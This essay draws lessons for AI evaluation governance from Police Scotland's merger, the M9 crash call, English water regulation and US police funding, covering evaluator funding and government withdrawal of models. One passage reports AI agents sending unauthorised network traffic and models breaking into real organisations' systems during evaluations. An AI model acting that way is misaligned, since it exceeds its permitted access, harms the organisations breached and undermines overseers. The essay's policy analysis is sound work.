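The estimated saving depends on what eight separate forces would have spent by now, which nobody can observe. The bodies that merged had been spending about £1.6 billion a year in real terms. In 2025/26 the government gave policing £1.5 billion for running costs, roughly £100 million less, which is about a third of the claimed saving. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and the old forces' costs might have risen without the merger, so the larger estimate could still be right.

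Some of the saving came from having fewer officers and putting off repairs, rather than from doing the same work more cheaply. Scotland had about 950 fewer officers in March 2025 than at the merger, a drop of 5 per cent. Police Scotland has also built up a £245 million backlog of building maintenance since the reform, which somebody will have to pay for later.

Moving the police from local to central government created further financial problems. The new bodies could no longer borrow or keep reserves, which makes multi-year building projects hard to plan. Until 2018 they also could not reclaim value added tax, although local forces had been able to. These problems came from the legal form Scotland chose, and eight forces under central government would probably have had them too.

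### Local policing after the merger

The share of Scottish adults who said their local police were doing a good or excellent job fell from 61 per cent in 2012/13 to 45 per cent in 2023/24. England and Wales kept their 43 separate forces, and their own crime survey also recorded a fall, from roughly 60 to roughly 50 per cent over a similar period. If the two surveys are comparable, about ten of Scotland's 16 points may be unrelated to the merger, which would make the Scottish fall weaker evidence against it.

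The remaining gap is consistent with official findings. Audit Scotland and HM Inspectorate of Constabulary in Scotland report that the new force emphasised national specialist work more than community policing. Council leaders told them that senior local officers changed posts too often and that national initiatives worked differently from place to place. A government-commissioned evaluation in 2019 found less duplication and better access to specialists, but the benefits for local policing were less clear. The Scottish Government's *Evaluation of police and fire reform year 4* reports that early centralisation often caused tension with local staff and partners.

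The Scottish Parliament's Justice Committee reached a similarly mixed verdict that year. Scottish Legal News' *Justice Committee report highlights Police Scotland failings six years after unification* reports that the committee found more consistent service and fairer access to specialists, but traced many of the early problems to poor financial management, unclear responsibilities and too little attention to what officers and staff thought.

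An outside body can find a problem without having the power to make anyone fix it. At the time of the 2026 assessment, Police Scotland had around 250 open recommendations from inspectors and auditors. Its performance measures still had no targets or baselines, so the auditors could not tell how much it was improving.

### The M9 call

On the morning of 5 July 2015, a car carrying John Yuill and Lamara Bell left the M9 motorway near Stirling and went down an embankment. Yuill died soon afterwards. A farmer saw the car at about 11:30 and rang the police. The officer who answered wrote the details in his notebook but never entered them in the computer system, and no one went to look. Another member of the public found the car three days later, with Bell still alive inside. She died in hospital on 12 July.

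A fatal accident inquiry concluded in 2024 that Bell would probably have survived if help had come on the first day. BBC News' *M9 crash victim's suffering 'almost incomprehensible'* reports that the officer was a sergeant who had volunteered for overtime at the Bilston Glen call centre. Nobody had trained him properly on its systems. The force also had no way to compare the calls it received with the action it took, so his mistake went unnoticed.

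The centre was short of staff that summer, and its three separate call-handling systems confused some officers, according to STV News' *M9 crash victim Lamara Bell endured 'almost incomprehensible' suffering*. The force later pleaded guilty to health and safety failings and paid a £100,000 fine. *HMA v the Office of the Chief Constable*, a statement by Scotland's prosecutors (COPFS), says the force had no system for learning from near misses.

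Police Scotland had been moving calls from local control rooms into fewer, larger centres, so the merger was part of the context for the lost call. But by 2024 the force had a unified network, and the sheriff who led the inquiry thought the risk of an undetected mistake was now "marginal". A force of this size can evidently handle calls safely. Overstretched staff and confusing systems are typical of a rushed transition, and a small force that relied on notebooks could also have lost the call.

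The table gives the most likely source of each problem.

| Problem | Most likely source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undertrained staff and confusing call systems | Transition | The force improved both without getting smaller |
| No check that calls led to action | Poor design | A force of any size needs one |
| No borrowing or reserves | Central government control | The limits come with the legal form |
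| Unclear responsibilities | Partly the 2012 Act | The law set up the relationships between the new bodies |
| Weaker community policing | Partly size | It outlasted the transition, but confidence also fell in England and Wales |

Supporters of a merger can be too quick to blame its problems on the transition. In STV News' *'Systemic problems' with police and fire services*, Margaret Mitchell, who chaired the Justice Committee, said that some of them came from the Act itself and were "not simply 'teething problems'". The transition also matters because it can last years. Bell died more than two years after the launch, and a new AI institute could have to evaluate several generations of models in that time.

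AI companies have also missed warning signs. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure of what had happened gave Anthropic a reason to check its own evaluations. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. If a single institute had kept OpenAI's report confidential, Anthropic might have searched later or not at all.

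### Four regulators for English water

Four public bodies regulate different parts of the English water industry. Ofwat controls prices and monitors companies' finances, the Environment Agency deals with pollution, the Drinking Water Inspectorate checks tap water, and Natural England protects wildlife sites.

Some problems fall under more than one regulator. When heavy rain fills the sewers, water companies release untreated sewage into rivers. How often this happens depends on both the Environment Agency's permits and how much Ofwat lets companies charge customers for new pipes and tanks, so each regulator can reasonably say that the other is responsible for part of the solution.

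In December 2024 another public watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection, concluded that Ofwat, the Environment Agency and the government department above them had all failed to comply with the law on these overflows. Although three bodies were involved, none had corrected the others. The watchdog was less involved in the problem because it neither issued the permits nor set the prices.

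In July 2025, the Independent Water Commission, chaired by Sir Jon Cunliffe, recommended that a single regulator in England take over Ofwat, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water work of the other two bodies. The commission wanted one regulator to supervise the whole of each company because a company's debts, pipes and pollution affect one another. But it wanted regional bodies to plan water systems.

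Merging the regulators makes it easier to know whom to blame, but the conflict between low bills and clean rivers remains. Two regulators can argue about it in public, whereas managers in a merged one could settle it privately. The new regulator would therefore need to publish the reasons for its decisions, and the Office for Environmental Protection would matter more.

The government accepted the main recommendation and set out its plans in January 2026. Ofwat exists by statute, so abolishing it takes an Act of Parliament, and the four regulators keep their duties until the new one takes over. No evidence yet shows whether the merged regulator will do better. The Scottish experience suggests the changeover needs as much attention as the final design.

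AI evaluation could easily repeat the problem with the sewage overflows. Suppose a government institute tests a model's hacking ability, a private firm looks for deception, and an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety policy. All three could do their jobs well while nobody decided whether the model was safe enough to release.

One body can be responsible for that decision even if many do the testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a record of every important decision before anyone acts on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. A named person would then have to answer for a release. They propose this for AI companies, but a government that approves or blocks models could keep the same record.

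### Federal money and local police

The United States still has thousands of separate police forces, as Ostrom's side wanted, but Peter Boettke, Jayme Lemke and Liya Palagashvili argue in *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* that many of them moved in the same direction. In their account, as federal, state and local agencies responded to one another's incentives, federal priorities displaced local ones, police became more militarised and real partnerships with residents weakened.

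Federal money and equipment help to explain how. Since 1984, local police who work with federal agents on a case have been able to keep up to 80 per cent of the property seized. If they seize $100,000 from a drug dealer in a state whose law sends such money to schools, they may get nothing under state law but as much as $80,000 by the federal route. This gives police a reason to spend more time on drugs without any federal order to do so. Washington has also given local forces surplus military equipment and, since 1994, grants to hire officers.

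Residents also wanted action on drugs, so federal incentives can't be the whole explanation. The 1994 Act that paid for new officers also gave the Justice Department the power it used to investigate Ferguson. The same central government can pressure local police forces to become alike and still be a useful outside check on them.

A rough way to measure this kind of dependence is to count funders instead of organisations. If *s* is each funder's share of the money, then:

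effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of every *s*²)

Suppose twenty evaluators share a pool of money, 60 per cent of it from one foundation and 20 per cent from each of two others. The effective number of funders is 1 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 2.3. The field would hardly change if one evaluator closed, but most of the evaluators could close if they lost the main foundation.

### Who pays the AI evaluators

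Taxpayers fund both the American and British institutes. METR takes no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from the British institute, so a cut to that institute's budget could weaken METR too. METR also received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors.

Three other evaluators, Apollo Research, SecureBio and RAND, have all received funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. This doesn't show that any of the three has been lenient with Anthropic, and a foundation that worries about AI might prefer evaluators who find dangers. But a funder's preference in either direction could affect all three at once.

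Commercial evaluators have different ties. Goodfire, which now studies OpenAI's models from inside the company, raised money in 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Irregular has venture capital funding and works for the companies whose models it tests.

Publicly funded evaluators also face pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on the AI companies they regulate for some of their operations, and in some cases for investments and taxes. A minister who wants a developer to build a data centre may not want a harsh report on that developer's model.

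Having several kinds of funder would be better than just having more evaluators. Three evaluators, one funded by a tax, one by an industry levy and one by a foundation, would be less likely to all stop reporting at the same time than ten that depended on the same foundation.

### The Anthropic models withdrawn in June

An American executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

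In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded from these events that the United States now licensed models in practice. That label is disputable, because no law requires a developer to get permission and two cases don't establish a rule. Still, any developer that watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to treat a government request as an order.

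The government has a serious argument for acting quickly. Export controls exist to protect national security, and leading models' ability to break into computer systems rose sharply in 2026. Once a model with a dangerous capability is on sale, it may cause harm before anyone can withdraw it. Access before release gives agencies time to test the model and repair their own systems. A purely voluntary scheme would be useless if a developer could ignore a serious warning.

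There are also good reasons for some secrecy. The government holds test questions and details of weaknesses, as well as companies' trade secrets and classified material, both of which American freedom-of-information law protects from disclosure.

Those reasons support withholding the test questions and many of the results, but they are much weaker for the framework itself, which the administration was still refusing to disclose in November. Disclosing who decides to hold back a model, what finding justifies it and how a developer can appeal would not teach the public anything useful about hacking. Officials may have had an excellent technical reason for stopping Anthropic's models, but without knowing these rules, outsiders can't tell whether they acted because of what the models could do or because of how the administration felt about the company.

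A captured institute could also make the opposite mistake by passing a favoured company's dangerous model. This would be harder to notice than wrongly blocking a model, because the company would have no reason to complain or go to court. An appeals process therefore protects developers but does little for the public, who need a second evaluator with permission to publish its results.

Reuters reported this year that officials from the American testing agency were to move to the White House. The move could give the testers more influence over decisions, but it would also put them closer to people with political reasons for wanting a particular result.

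### What the British institute publishes

When the UK AI Security Institute published its results from Zero Energy, its simulated company network, it disclosed the limits of the test. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake had given the models more access at the start than the institute intended. An agency that wanted only to look competent might have left out the mistake. These disclosures help readers judge how far the results apply to a real company.

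The institute is still part of the government, so ministers can change what it looks for. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Readers can't use the hacking results it chose to publish to judge problems it never tested for. It also needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, so it can't investigate an American decision just because that decision looks suspicious.

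Even so, it is the closest thing AI testing has to Ostrom's outside agency. An American official who wanted to hide a dangerous result could not order the British institute to hide it too, and the EU AI Office has its own legal power to evaluate models. But American export controls can restrict what American companies send abroad. The law that took Anthropic's models off the market might also be used to keep a model from foreign testers.

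An outside check within the United States would be harder to cut off. Congress could give its own auditors access to a random sample of the agency's decisions, including the secret ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor read the full record of each decision an AI company makes, while the public gets a summary. The same rule would work for governments. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence. The public would at least know that the government had stopped a model, who had made the decision and whether anyone had objected.
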